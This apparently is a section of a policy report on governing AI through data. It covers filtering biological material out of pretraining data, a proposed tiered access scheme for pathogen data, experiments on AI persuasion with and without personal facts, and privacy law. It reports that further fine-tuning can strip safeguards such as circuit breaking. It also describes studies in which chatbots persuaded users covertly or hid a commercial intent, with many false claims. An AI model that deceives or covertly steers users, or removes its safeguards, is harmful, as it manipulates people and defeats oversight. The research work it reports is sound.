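AI may soon change the economics of steering as well. According to Chan and colleagues, Anthropic reports that AI did 1% of the company's research and development work under only broad human supervision in March 2026, and 26% by August. AI systems have also found better solutions to one safety research problem than human experts did. An AI agent can change topic without retraining or a new laboratory, so the switching costs that Myers measured would hardly apply, and the direction of research would depend mostly on how companies divide their compute. These agents progress fastest where a program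 can check the result within minutes. Such checks are often possible for a model's speed or accuracy but much harder for its honesty when it is unobserved, so automated research could widen the gap between capability and safety even at a company that gave both equal compute.

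## Experiments that withhold biological data from training

Funders can influence what scientists study next, but they can't take back published data, and AI developers can train on all of it. Harari's alternative was to control the data. Biology offers the clearest test of that idea, although the data describes viruses and proteins instead of people. Since 2025, several groups have trained AI models that differ only in whether their training data included certain biological material, then compared what the models could do.

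### Why data may be the best point of control in biology

A program can become very good at chess or Go without studying any human games, because its makers can give it the rules and let it play against itself. The National Academies point out that most of biology's underlying rules are unknown, so a biological model has to find patterns in measurements instead.

Good biological measurements take a lot of work to produce. AlphaFold learned from about 200,000 protein structures that laboratories had determined over decades, and *Importance of Data in AI-Enabled Biological Models* calls this combination of size and quality exceptional in biology. Public databases contain millions of viral sequences, but few come with measurements of how infectious the virus is or how well it evades the immune system. Even for SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19, detailed measurements cover only a small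 fraction of the possible mutations. The National Academies judged in 2025 that existing models could not reliably predict how easily a virus would spread, largely because the data to train them did not exist.

Governments could therefore use data to anticipate new AI abilities as well as to control them. If a laboratory plans a large new dataset that links viral sequences to virulence, a government can see that a new AI ability may follow and can act before anyone trains the model. Monitoring compute would not provide this warning, because biological models need relatively little compute.

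The case for controlling data fails if models can manage without the withheld material, or if withholding it ruins their useful abilities too.

### Language models trained without dangerous text

The most thorough test on language models is *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), from EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, and the British government's AI Security Institute. The researchers trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens of text. They trained one on unfiltered text and the others on text from which they had removed documents related to dual-use biology.

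The researchers had a language model list terms typical of specialist papers on the subject, then searched every document for those terms and flagged any that contained enough of them. The strict version of the filter discarded all flagged documents, which made up 8.42% of documents in the main stage of training and 9.36% in a shorter final stage. In a milder version, a small AI classifier checked the flagged documents from the final stage and restored those that looked harmless, which reduced the share discarded there to 4.96%. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the compute used for training.

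To test what the models had learned, O'Brien and colleagues used WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions that serves as a fairly harmless stand-in for knowledge about biological weapons. Always picking the longest of the four answers scored 46%, when blind guessing should score 25%, so the researchers dropped the questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. They also made a harder version in which the model had to judge each answer separately. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, but did about as well as the unfiltered model on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading.

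Users can train an open-weight model further, so the effects of filtering its data also have to withstand that training. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtered models were resistant to relearning the missing material through up to 10,000 steps (rounds of adjustments to the weights) of further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after pretraining, usually failed within a few hundred steps.

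Further training on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly disabled circuit breaking, a leading conventional safeguard that scrambles a model's internal processing when a dangerous topic comes up. The same training did not increase the filtered models' knowledge of the withheld biology. Companies routinely adapt open models by training them on their own documents, so they could remove a conventional safeguard without meaning to.

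Three hundred million tokens is not much, about 1/1,800 of the models' original training data. O'Brien and colleagues accept this, and add that someone who can run a hundred training steps can almost certainly run thousands. They expect finding the right text to be harder. WMDP's datasets and questions cost more than $200,000 to produce, and dangerous material would probably take more expertise to assemble. If O'Brien and colleagues are right, the filter's strength depends on how hard it is to get the missing data elsewhere.

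The filter did not stop models from using information supplied in the prompt. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and gave the models each question along with the abstract that contained the answer. The models trained on filtered data answered well. Adding circuit breaking to the filter blocked most of these answers, but no combination of defences withstood attacks that combined further training with supplied text.

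O'Brien and colleagues argue that a person who can give the model the right passage has already found it and may gain little from the model. This argument was more convincing for the small models in the experiment than it is for current agents, which can search through many papers and explain how they fit together. The weakness can even be useful to a company that runs a model on its own servers, because the company could keep the withheld knowledge in a separate database and connect it only for users it trusts.

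The researchers also trained the models on false biology, hoping that false information would be harder to correct than missing information. This failed, and training on the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores, possibly because exposure to the subject improved their guesses.

The experiment's limits matter for policy. The models were small, and the researchers stopped training once the unfiltered one could answer half of the original WMDP-Bio questions. Multiple-choice questions also measure what a model can recall rather than how well it can help a person carry out a plan. O'Brien has warned on the forum LessWrong that companies may be treating filtering as a robust solution, although aggressive filtering "won't hold up as model capabilities improve".

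Anthropic published a similar experiment in the same month, August 2025. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes removing text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data. A classifier scored each document for harmfulness, and the researchers discarded those above a chosen threshold. They then added documents from a larger pool so that the filtered and unfiltered models trained on the same number of documents.

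The model's accuracy on dangerous questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would give 25%, so its advantage over guessing shrank from 8.7 points to 5.8, a drop of one third. Tests of general knowledge, computer code and prose showed no significant loss, though the results for mathematics were noisy. The effect is modest, and the model had little dangerous knowledge to lose. Chen and colleagues did not test whether further training would restore the lost knowledge.

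Chen and colleagues' work on the classifiers may be more useful to a regulator than their headline result. They had no labelled documents to test the classifiers on, so they had an AI write harmful and harmless ones. A large model that followed written instructions about what to flag did best, scoring 0.96 on a scale where 1 means no misses and no false alarms. But when they used it as a second check on real training data, the resulting model did slightly better on the dangerous questions than one trained without any filter. They suspect that real documents differ too much from the invented ones. A regulator who approved filters by their score on such a test could approve one that doesn't work. The reliable check is to train a model on the filtered data and test it, but few outsiders can afford to do that.

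### Biological models trained without viruses

Specialised biological models learn from protein or DNA sequences much as language models learn from text. Developers usually publish the models' weights. According to the AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), some have justified this by citing their filtering of the training data.

Developers have filtered the training data of two prominent models in this way. The open version of ESM3, which generates proteins, was trained without a large set of viral proteins. Evo 2, which works with DNA, was trained without the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, a group that includes animals, plants and fungi. Bloomfield and colleagues report that ESM3 became noticeably worse at tasks involving viruses, and that Evo 2 did poorly at predicting how mutations affect viruses that infect people. Further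 training has since partly made up for the data excluded from Evo 2.

Neither case shows how such a filter behaves in larger models. Evo 2 also has no unfiltered version to compare with, so nobody can say how much of its weakness came from the filter. Researchers from the AI Security Institute, Oxford and elsewhere set out to fill these gaps in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026). They trained copies of ESM-2, a widely used protein model, at five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, some on the whole protein database and others on versions without viral proteins.

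In one test, the models ranked mutations by their likely effect on a protein, and the researchers compared this ranking with laboratory results. A score of 1 means the two rankings agree perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated. The table shows how much this score improved from the smallest model to the largest.

| | Model trained on all proteins | Model trained without viral proteins |
|---|---|---|
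| Gain on viral proteins | 0.196 | 0.071 |
| Gain on other proteins | 0.232 | 0.231 |

Withholding viral data cut the larger model's gain on viruses to about a third and left its gain on everything else practically unchanged. In the basic test of predicting missing parts of a protein, the filter's effect grew with each increase in model size. This is encouraging for data controls, because bigger models might have inferred the missing material.

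A narrow filter also had much of the effect of a broad one. The broadest filter removed all viral proteins and their close relatives, 4.8% of the database. The narrowest removed only proteins from viruses that infect people, 0.11% of the database. In a model with 650 million parameters, the narrowest filter worsened predictions about viral proteins nearly two thirds as much as the broadest. If that holds for other models, a government could considerably weaken such predictions by restricting very little data.

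The effect was uneven across viruses, however. A single family accounted for about three quarters of the largest model's loss on the basic test, and it was the only one for which the researchers could be confident that mutation predictions had worsened. The unfiltered model did best on that family. On most other viruses, it performed too poorly for a filter to make much difference. ESM-2 does poorly on viruses compared with other protein models, so filtering might remove more ability from a better model.

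Someone with modest computing resources and the missing proteins could also undo the filter, restoring nearly all of the lost performance. The computing needed rose with the size of the model, and Maiwald and colleagues think that it could become a real obstacle for much larger ones. They treat the 10,000 steps in *Deep Ignorance* as roughly the amount of training needed to reverse that paper's filter. Most of the proteins they withheld are in public databases, so the missing data is far easier to find than O'Brien and colleagues hoped dangerous text would be.

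Maiwald and colleagues trained each model only once and for less time than the original ESM-2. They measured ability with viral proteins, and nobody yet has a method for converting such scores into a risk of harm. But the experiment makes it hard to defend releasing a model's weights on the grounds that its developers filtered the training data, when others can download the data they removed. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that developers may also need to control access to the models, or governments may need to control access to the data.

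### Biosecurity Data Levels

After the 2025 meeting that marked fifty years since Asilomar, more than 100 researchers endorsed an appeal to prevent the use of AI for "deliberately harmful applications such as bioweapons development". The appeal included a call for a system of data access control. Rozenshtein, Pannu and Bloomfield (2026), in *Why Data Governance Is the Key to AI Biosecurity*, trace the proposal for Biosecurity Data Levels to this anniversary. Bloomfield, Black and colleagues (2026) published the proposal in Science in February 2026, in *Biological data governance in an age of AI*, and presented it as an expansion of the appeal. The 100 researchers had signed the earlier and much more general appeal, although Axios reported in *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* that they had endorsed the framework itself.

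A longer workshop paper from the same month contains most of the detail. It sorts data by what an AI model could learn from it.

| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Access control |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything not listed below, which covers the vast majority of biological data | None, with optional monitoring |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other eukaryotes | Managed access |
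| BDL-2 | Traits of viruses that could cause pandemics in animals, such as which species they infect | Accreditation of the user's identity |
| BDL-3 | Traits of viruses likely to infect people, such as how easily they spread | Approval of each use |
| BDL-4 | What would make a potential pandemic virus more dangerous than known natural strains | Screening in advance |

Each level adds technical safeguards to those of the level below. At BDL-1, the holder of the data would record who downloads what, limit how much they can download and look for unusual behaviour, such as a large download by someone about to leave their job. BDL-2 would add physical security keys and hidden marks in the data to help trace leaks. Some of these tools are immature. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge, for instance, that the marks are hard to preserve when people edit the data.

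At the two highest levels, researchers would work inside a secure research environment, sending their code to the data and getting only checked results back. OpenSAFELY, a British system for studying health records, already works this way. But systems for patient data don't have to support large AI training runs, so these environments would need much more computing power. Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to help pay for a shared platform, since small laboratories couldn't afford their own.

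Training raises another difficulty, because a model retains much of what it learned from the data even when it is moved elsewhere. NIH's All of Us programme, which holds volunteers' health and genetic records, lets researchers build a model inside its system but not take it out. The National Academies think this restriction may make the programme a poor example for governing the data that AI developers need. Bloomfield and colleagues would apply much the same restriction to the weights of models trained on the most hazardous material. A vaccine company could then build a useful model but not run it on its own computers.

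An independent Pathogen Data Board, with experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics, would write the rules. Bloomfield and colleagues don't want NIH to be in charge in the long run, because an agency that funds research is not a neutral judge of its risks. The rules would also cover privately funded laboratories, which many earlier American policies left out.

A scientist would classify a dataset before collecting it, ideally with a simple tool from the board, and a local or regional committee would check the classification by a guaranteed deadline. The board would review the most worrying kinds of experiment. Scientists could appeal to an independent body. These provisions address complaints about how NIH shares human genetic data. Its committees can take months to decide, often without a clear explanation, and applicants have little or no way to appeal.

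The proposed controls would apply only to newly created data, so they would not restrict the public sequences that made Maiwald's filter so easy to reverse. This also means the filtering experiments support the proposal only indirectly. They removed published text and sequences, while the upper tiers mainly cover measurements of what viruses do. None of the experiments tested how much a model loses when that kind of data is withheld.

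### Can anyone separate harmful data from useful data?

The National Academies doubted that anyone can pick out the risky data in advance, because developers can't easily tell which parts of the training data lead a neural network to a particular prediction. The same information that helps a model predict what makes a virus more harmful may also help it confirm that the weakened virus in a vaccine is safe. The Academies thought it unworkable to exclude whole categories of data instead, because the best models depend on using everything available.

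The later experiments weaken the second part of this objection. O'Brien and colleagues removed more than 8% of their documents, and Maiwald and colleagues removed every viral protein, without measurable harm to most of the unrelated abilities they tested. A developer can therefore feasibly exclude a large category of data if it doesn't need the model to work in that category.

These experiments measure how well a filter separates viral from non-viral biology, but they give little evidence of how well it separates misuse from legitimate use, the distinction behind the Misuse-Use Tradeoff. Researchers who rely on a filtered model to study viruses, such as vaccine designers, lose as much as an attacker would. Bloomfield and colleagues answer that their proposal would let qualified researchers keep using the data under supervision, so these researchers would face delays and paperwork instead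 of lost knowledge.

That cost could still be large, as it seems to have been for anthrax research after 2002. Data controls should be cheaper because data needs no guards or sealed laboratories, but their cost also depends heavily on how clear the definitions are. Bloomfield and colleagues criticise earlier policies for asking scientists whether a dangerous result is "reasonably anticipated", but use the same phrase to define each of their own restricted tiers. They expect the board to replace it with specific lists of virus families, types of data and quantities. Until those lists exist, it is hard to judge whether the National Academies' objection can be answered.

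### Can models learn the same things from open data?

The tiers rest on the assumption that a model needs closely related data to acquire an ability. In particular, Bloomfield and colleagues assume that genetic sequences alone reveal little about how a virus behaves in a cell or body, so a model also needs laboratory measurements. They acknowledge that several existing models already predict something about viral fitness from sequences alone. If models can infer enough from large amounts of sequence data, restricting the measurements will achieve little, and Bloomfield and colleagues say their framework would then need revision.

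Maiwald and colleagues provide the best evidence so far, and most of it supports the proposal. When they removed only some families of viruses from the training data, the models became worse mainly on those families, and evidently did not make up for the gap by learning from related viruses. However, additional training on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins, which no tier would restrict, recovered part of the filtered model's lost ability to predict the effects of viral mutations.

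These results concern one kind of model, and not a very large one. General-purpose AI may also combine biological models with the published literature in ways that a test of a single model can't capture. The assumption looks reasonable for now, but a government that adopted the tiers should keep repeating this kind of experiment on newer models, and the authors also ask for regular reassessment.

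### Would the controls have slowed the response to COVID-19?

In *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), Stephen Turner of the University of Virginia asks how the system would have worked in January 2020. He admires the proposal but thinks it might have placed much of the early research on SARS-CoV-2 in BDL-3 or BDL-4, including the findings vaccine developers needed about how the virus enters human cells and escapes antibodies.

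Bloomfield and colleagues foresaw this problem and would lift restrictions on data about a pathogen that is causing a significant outbreak. Turner replies that this exception would be hardest to use when it was most needed. Scientists openly shared the first SARS-CoV-2 genome on January 10, 2020, before most governments had begun an emergency response. Moderna and BioNTech were choosing vaccine candidates before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. An expert panel would have had to recognise the danger during those weeks, perhaps before its first meeting.

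The difficulty may go further than Turner suggests. The workshop paper lists sequences of viruses that infect eukaryotes as an example of BDL-1 data. Under that definition, even the first genome would have needed managed access unless someone had already granted an exception. Filling in a short registration form would have done little harm, but waiting several days for approval would have mattered.

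Restrictions could instead lapse automatically when health authorities report a new virus in people, and stay lifted until the board acts to restore them. This would remove the delay, but nobody could withdraw the released data once the outbreak was over, and false alarms would release data for no benefit. These drawbacks seem acceptable for sequences and for most early studies of a virus that is already spreading. They are much harder to accept for BDL-4 data on how to make such a virus worse, which vaccine developers would seldom need in the first weeks.

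### Adoption by December 2026

No government or research funder is publicly known to have adopted Biosecurity Data Levels, or a similar system for pathogen data, by December 2026. Bloomfield and colleagues suggested that NIH could write a first version of the rules if Congress was slow to act. In August, NIH published a draft of a new biosafety policy and asked for comments by October 19. The policy, described in NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), would extend the agency's recombinant DNA guidelines to all biohazards, reduce red tape for low-risk work and strengthen the committees that oversee safety at each institution. It covers laboratory safety, not who may train AI on the results. The institutional committees could one day review datasets too, but they would need new expertise.

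In the same month, a Harvard group led by Elizabeth Sherwood-Randall and Michael McQuade published *Deterrence by Resilience* (2026), which includes a set of recommendations specifically on governing biological data. The report treats data governance as one part of prevention, alongside oversight of general-purpose AI, biological AI tools and the companies that make synthetic DNA. Turner's *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) also treats data controls as one layer among several, and pairs them with a proposal to check who uses finished biological tools.

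American science policy has mostly favoured openness. In 2003 NIH began requiring a plan for sharing data from its larger grants, with exemptions for concerns about biosafety or national security. In 2007 it extended the requirement to genetic association studies of any size. The access controls it has since built mainly protect the privacy of patients and volunteers. The National Academies want federal agencies to produce more public biological data for AI, and the White House's Genesis Mission, announced in late 2025, aims to train AI on huge scientific datasets. The gain-of-function policy of July 2026 may, as a side effect, reduce the supply of the most dangerous data by leaving some experiments unfunded, but it does not control access to the data that laboratories still produce.

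For now, developers decide for themselves what to leave out. O'Brien and colleagues noted in 2025 that several leading companies had mentioned filtering harmful material from their training data, but none had explained precisely what they removed or how they checked the result. Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins University, who co-wrote the data-level proposal, told Axios that the lack of expert guidance leaves some developers "to make their best guess". A developer that cautiously leaves out more data makes its model somewhat less useful, and other developers can still train on the same public data.

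## Studies of personal data, persuasion and privacy law

Keeping viral data out of training makes a model worse at tasks involving viruses. Harari, who thought data was the easiest factor to regulate, similarly assumed that an AI would be much worse at manipulating people it knew little about. Several groups of researchers have tested this by having AI models try to change people's minds, with and without information about them.

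### Debates with and without personal facts

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), 900 people debated questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each person argued an assigned side for about ten minutes against either another participant or GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. In half of the debates, the opponent received six facts about the person: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

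GPT-4 with the six facts was the most persuasive opponent. The odds that a participant ended up agreeing more with the opponent were 81.2% higher against it than against a human who had no facts. This means GPT-4 was more persuasive than the human in 64.4% of the cases where they differed (1.812 ÷ 2.812). Humans who received the same facts were no more persuasive than humans who didn't.

This result can't settle the question about data, because the more persuasive opponent was an AI and also had the facts. A privacy law would remove only the facts, so the relevant comparison is between GPT-4 with them and GPT-4 without them. Salvi and colleagues originally reported a significant difference there (P = 0.04, meaning that a gap this large would arise by chance about 4% of the time if the facts made no difference). After finding a calculation error, they published an *Author Correction* in September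 2026 that changed the figure to P = 0.07, which misses the usual threshold of 0.05. Their best estimate is still that the facts raised the odds by 48.7%, but the plausible range runs from a 2.9% reduction to a 127.6% increase. With about 150 debates in each group, the experiment was too small to distinguish a large benefit from none.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The persuasive conditions moved opinions by an average of 9.4 points compared with a control group.

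The researchers tried three ways of personalising the conversation. They told the model what the participant thought and why, trained models on conversations that included this information and nine further facts such as age and party, and had a second model use the same information to choose among possible replies. No method added more than one point. The table compares their average effect with that of other changes to the model.

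| Change | Extra persuasion (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Personalising the conversation | 0.43 |
| Training the model with ten times as much compute | 1.59 |
| Telling it to argue with facts and evidence, rather than just to be persuasive | 2.29 |
| Having a second model pick the most persuasive reply (open-weight models) | 2.32 |
| Using a later version of GPT-4o instead of an earlier one | 3.50 |

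The two versions of GPT-4o were about the same size, but OpenAI trained them differently after pretraining. If these results hold outside the experiment, a government worried about manipulation should focus more on how companies train and instruct their models than on the data the models have about each user.

Models persuaded people mostly by making a lot of checkable claims, and many of those claims were wrong. The later GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time when told to use information, and 78% of the time under other instructions. The false claims don't seem to have been what persuaded people, since a model told to make things up was no more persuasive. But training a model to persuade may also make it less truthful.

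Controls on the largest companies would not be enough, though, because anyone with modest resources could make a small model more persuasive. Choosing the best of at least 12 replies raised the persuasive effect of one small open-weight model from about 6 points to 9, matching the earlier GPT-4o.

The method also needed data about people, but of a different kind. Hackenburg and colleagues trained the second model on 56,283 conversations, with a record of how each person's opinion changed. For open-weight models, training on the reactions of thousands of strangers helped about five times as much as providing information about the person in the conversation. The training helped the most advanced models less, adding 0.63 points on average, but AI companies have far more conversations to train on than the researchers did. Limiting the use of chat logs to train models to persuade would therefore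 make more sense than limiting what a chatbot remembers about its user.

### Later experiments on tailoring

Smaller studies of tailored messages have had mixed results. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz and colleagues, 2024) found that messages matched to a reader's personality or values worked better in marketing, politics and health. Part of its evidence was readers' ratings of how persuasive the messages were, which is a weaker test than a change of opinion. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

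In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026) measured behaviour instead. Participants read appeals for six cancer charities and decided how to divide a ten-cent bonus. In the first study, of 658 people, appeals matched to participants' age, sex, politics and religiosity did not raise significantly more money than generic ones. In the second, of 642 people, participants gave an average of 13.7% of the bonus in response to matched appeals and 11.1% in response to generic ones. Readers also disliked AI-written appeals tailored to a different sort of person, so a persuader who relies on inaccurate data may do worse than one who uses none.

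Tailoring can also backfire when it is accurate. In Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang's *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), 407 people decided whether an imaginary city should set aside money for the risks of a flood barrier, as experts advised. An AI assistant then argued against the experts, and the version that did not refer to the person's job or hobbies was the most persuasive. The tailored versions said they were using the participant's background, which may have seemed artificial, so a subtler version might do better. But every version led most people who had first sided with the experts to change their decision.

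In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) show how much a company can achieve with instructions alone. They asked 2,012 people to choose an e-book from a real catalogue and secretly marked a fifth of the titles as sponsored.

| How the researchers promoted sponsored books | Participants who chose one |
|---|---|
| High in ordinary search results | 22.4% |
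| First in a chatbot's recommendations | 26.8% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% |
| Same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% |

The second and third rows differ only in an instruction to the chatbot. The warning and labels made no statistically significant difference, and when the chatbot hid its intent, participants' accuracy in identifying the promoted books was below 10%. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* reports a similar result for political messages. When a message was labeled as AI-written, 94.6% of readers believed the label, but the message changed their views about as much as it did without one. These results are discouraging for the rule that Harari wanted first in 2023, that an AI must disclose that it is an AI. Knowing did little to protect people in these studies, though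 they may still have a right to know.

### Actions and everyday use

Most of these studies measured opinions, which may be a poor guide to what people do. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had AI models ask 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions. Signing rose by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. But the versions of the AI that changed opinions most did not get the most signatures. The small effect of personal data on opinions might therefore not carry over to behaviour.

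Hackenburg and colleagues also found that the extra signatures came mainly from people who already agreed with the cause. This suggests that a campaign could use personal data to identify its supporters, even though it may not need to know their age or personality to write a good message. Experiments on tailoring miss this use because they gave the AI participants to talk to. Outside an experiment, someone has to find the right people and get them to talk, and records of political views would help with that.

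Even a company that runs a popular chatbot has difficulty getting people to talk about politics. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built their own chatbot for *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. In the four weeks before the experiment began, 3,160 people used it for ordinary tasks. Participants could import the personal preferences they had given another AI. For the next eight weeks, the chatbot covertly argued against some users' views on universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject fitted the conversation. Another group had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

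The eight weeks of quiet persuasion shifted views by 0.034 standard deviations, or 0.05 points on a five-point scale. The single open conversation shifted them by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much. In a vote on such a payment, the first effect would be about 1 percentage point and the second about 21. Four in ten users in the first group never encountered the subject, and the views of those who did changed little. Users in this group also rated their chatbot as more biased and were less willing to recommend it.

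Velez and colleagues gave the chatbot restrained instructions and no special training in persuasion, so a determined company could probably produce a larger effect. Even a small effect could decide a close election. But a company that tries harder to persuade users becomes easier to catch, because outside auditors can ask its chatbot the same questions every week and notice when the answers change.

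Attachment to a chatbot may not depend much on personal data either. In Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues' *Tailored to you* (2026), 992 people talked to an AI about relationships every day for five days. Some versions of the AI remembered earlier conversations or had information from a long questionnaire. How close people felt to the AI and how useful they found it depended more on repeated use than on personalisation, though personalisation affected how they shared information and sought advice. Five days is short, but on this evidence a rule against remembering users would not stop them from growing close to a chatbot.

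Together, the experiments make data protection look like a weak defence against persuasion. They don't test everything Harari feared, because none gave the AI years of private messages, a record of someone's movements or readings from their body. They also don't test the harm of having private information exposed, which is the sort of harm data protection law is mainly about. The teenager in Harari's story suffers if a hostile government learns that he is gay, whether or not anyone then tries to persuade him.

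### What data protection law does

The best-known privacy law is the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. It covers any information about an identifiable person, and it binds foreign companies that offer services to people in the EU. An organisation needs one of six legal grounds to use this information, such as consent or carrying out a contract. AI companies mostly rely on "legitimate interests", which requires them to show that they need the data and that people's rights do not outweigh that need. Meta used this ground in 2025 when it began training AI on Europeans' public posts.

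The law also limits what companies can use personal data for. An online bookshop needs a customer's address to deliver a book, but it can't simply pass the customer's reading history to a political party. Customers can ask for a copy of the data the shop holds about them. They can also have it erased when the shop no longer needs it or when they withdraw consent, unless an exception applies, such as a duty to keep tax records. Stricter rules protect data about health, politics, religion and sexual orientation. Companies that break the law risk fines of up to 4% of their worldwide annual turnover.

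Information that a company infers about someone can also count as personal data. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that publishing the name of an official's partner can amount to revealing the official's sexual orientation, because readers can infer it. This principle covers Harari's example almost exactly. But it is hard to enforce against chatbots, because a model can infer a user's traits from an ordinary conversation without ever writing them down. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) reviews evidence that existing technical protections, such as removing names from data, can't fully prevent such inferences.

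### Protecting data and owning it

In a 2018 essay, Harari asked for rules on who owns data. The GDPR gives people rights over information about themselves but doesn't make them its owners. An owner who sells a car loses any say in who drives it, but people keep their GDPR rights after handing over their information, and a company can't buy those rights from them. For example, someone who consents to the use of their data can change their mind the next day.

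Ownership of personal data could worsen the concentration that worried Harari. If a company offered a million people €5 each for their location history, most might accept, since one person's record is worth little by itself. For at most €5 million, the company would own a map of a whole city's habits, and the sellers would have no claim on it. People would at least be paid, and they could bargain for more if they sold together. But it is often unclear who would own the data. A message belongs as much to the person who received it as to the person who wrote it, and anyone who sells their DNA sequence also reveals a good deal about their siblings.

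### Erasing data from a trained model

Removing a person's data from a trained AI model is harder than deleting their row from a database. Each training example slightly changes a huge number of weights, and the same weights also hold what the model learned from everything else. The only sure way to remove one person's influence is to retrain the model without their data, which for a large model takes weeks on thousands of chips.

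In *Machine Unlearning* (2021), Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues proposed a faster way to erase records from a trained model. A developer divides the training data into parts, trains a separate model on each and combines their answers. With 20 parts, erasing one record means retraining one model, a twentieth of the work. The advantage shrinks as requests accumulate. Twenty random requests would affect about 13 of the 20 parts, since each part has a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of containing none of the records. Each model also learns from only a twentieth of the data, a serious drawback for language models, which need a lot of data.

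Other methods adjust the finished model until it stops producing the unwanted information. These changes may not last, because in the biology experiments further training quickly undid most safeguards that developers had added after pretraining. In practice, companies often just block answers about a person who complains, which leaves whatever the model learned in place.

How much this matters depends on what a model can reproduce. Models memorise some of their training text, though they don't keep copies of most of it. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues recovered hundreds of passages word for word from GPT-2, some containing people's names, phone numbers and email addresses. The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the EU's national privacy regulators, concluded in December 2024 that regulators must judge case by case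 whether a model trained on personal data is anonymous.

Regulators can also demand the deletion of a whole model. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission required the photo app company Everalbum to destroy the face recognition models it had built from users' pictures. That was a reasonable penalty for a small firm, but it is hard to imagine a regulator ordering a company to delete a model with hundreds of millions of users because it contains some of their phone numbers. Data protection is therefore much more effective before training than after it, as is control of pathogen data.

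### Measuring what privacy law costs

Researchers estimate the effect of a privacy law in the same way as the studies of stem cell and pathogen research, by comparing the affected group with a similar group that the law did not affect. Suppose European firms stored 100 units of data before a law and 120 afterwards, while similar American firms went from 100 to 150. The estimate depends on the assumption that European firms would also have reached 150 without the law. If so, the law cut their storage by 20%, from 150 to 120.

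*Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez-Hernández and colleagues, 2024) compares European and American firms using seven years of records from a large cloud computing provider. It estimates that the GDPR led European firms to store 26% less data and do 15% less computing than comparable American firms. The amount of data per unit of computing therefore fell by about 13% (0.74 ÷ 0.85 = 0.87). The law had the same effect on firms as a 20% rise in the cost of data.

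The fall in computing suggests that firms did not use computing power to replace the missing data, since they would then have bought more of it. Demirer and colleagues found that data and computing are strong complements, so firms that had less data also had less use for computers. This finding concerns ordinary business computing, and AI developers who repeat or rewrite their training text have more room to substitute. But it suggests that data rules can slow some uses of computing without restricting the computers themselves.

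For *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Janssen, Kesler and colleagues followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. They concluded that the GDPR caused about a third of the available apps to disappear, and that the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. Using a model of how people choose apps, they estimated that consumers' benefit from apps fell by about a third in the long run.

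These numbers are less certain than the ones on storage. The store sells the same apps around the world, so there is no clean comparison group that the law left unaffected, and the evidence rests mainly on timing. Many of the apps that vanished may have been abandoned or careless with data, and removing those would be part of the law's purpose. The fall in new apps is more worrying, because nobody can tell in advance which new apps will become popular.

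The GDPR may also have helped large companies at first, contrary to Harari's hopes for data rules. In *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg found that websites used 15% fewer outside technology suppliers for EU visitors in the week after enforcement began. Websites were more likely to keep large suppliers, so concentration in the supplier market rose by 17%. Both effects had mostly faded by the end of 2018, but they lasted among advertising suppliers.

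**Italy's block on ChatGPT.** Privacy regulators have also used data protection law to control a finished AI system. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) recounts that the Italian data protection authority blocked ChatGPT at the start of April 2023, citing privacy concerns. OpenAI restored the service four weeks later, after giving users more information and a way to object to the use of their data for training.

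Italy's block on ChatGPT made a good experiment because it was sudden and affected only one country. In *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) compared the daily output of programmers in Italy with that of programmers elsewhere in Europe, more than 36,000 in all. Experienced Italian programmers became less productive at routine tasks, while less experienced ones briefly produced more and better code. Before the block, the less experienced programmers may have been losing time to ChatGPT's mistakes, which were common in early 2023. A block today would probably reduce programmers' productivity much more, since AI now writes so much of their code.

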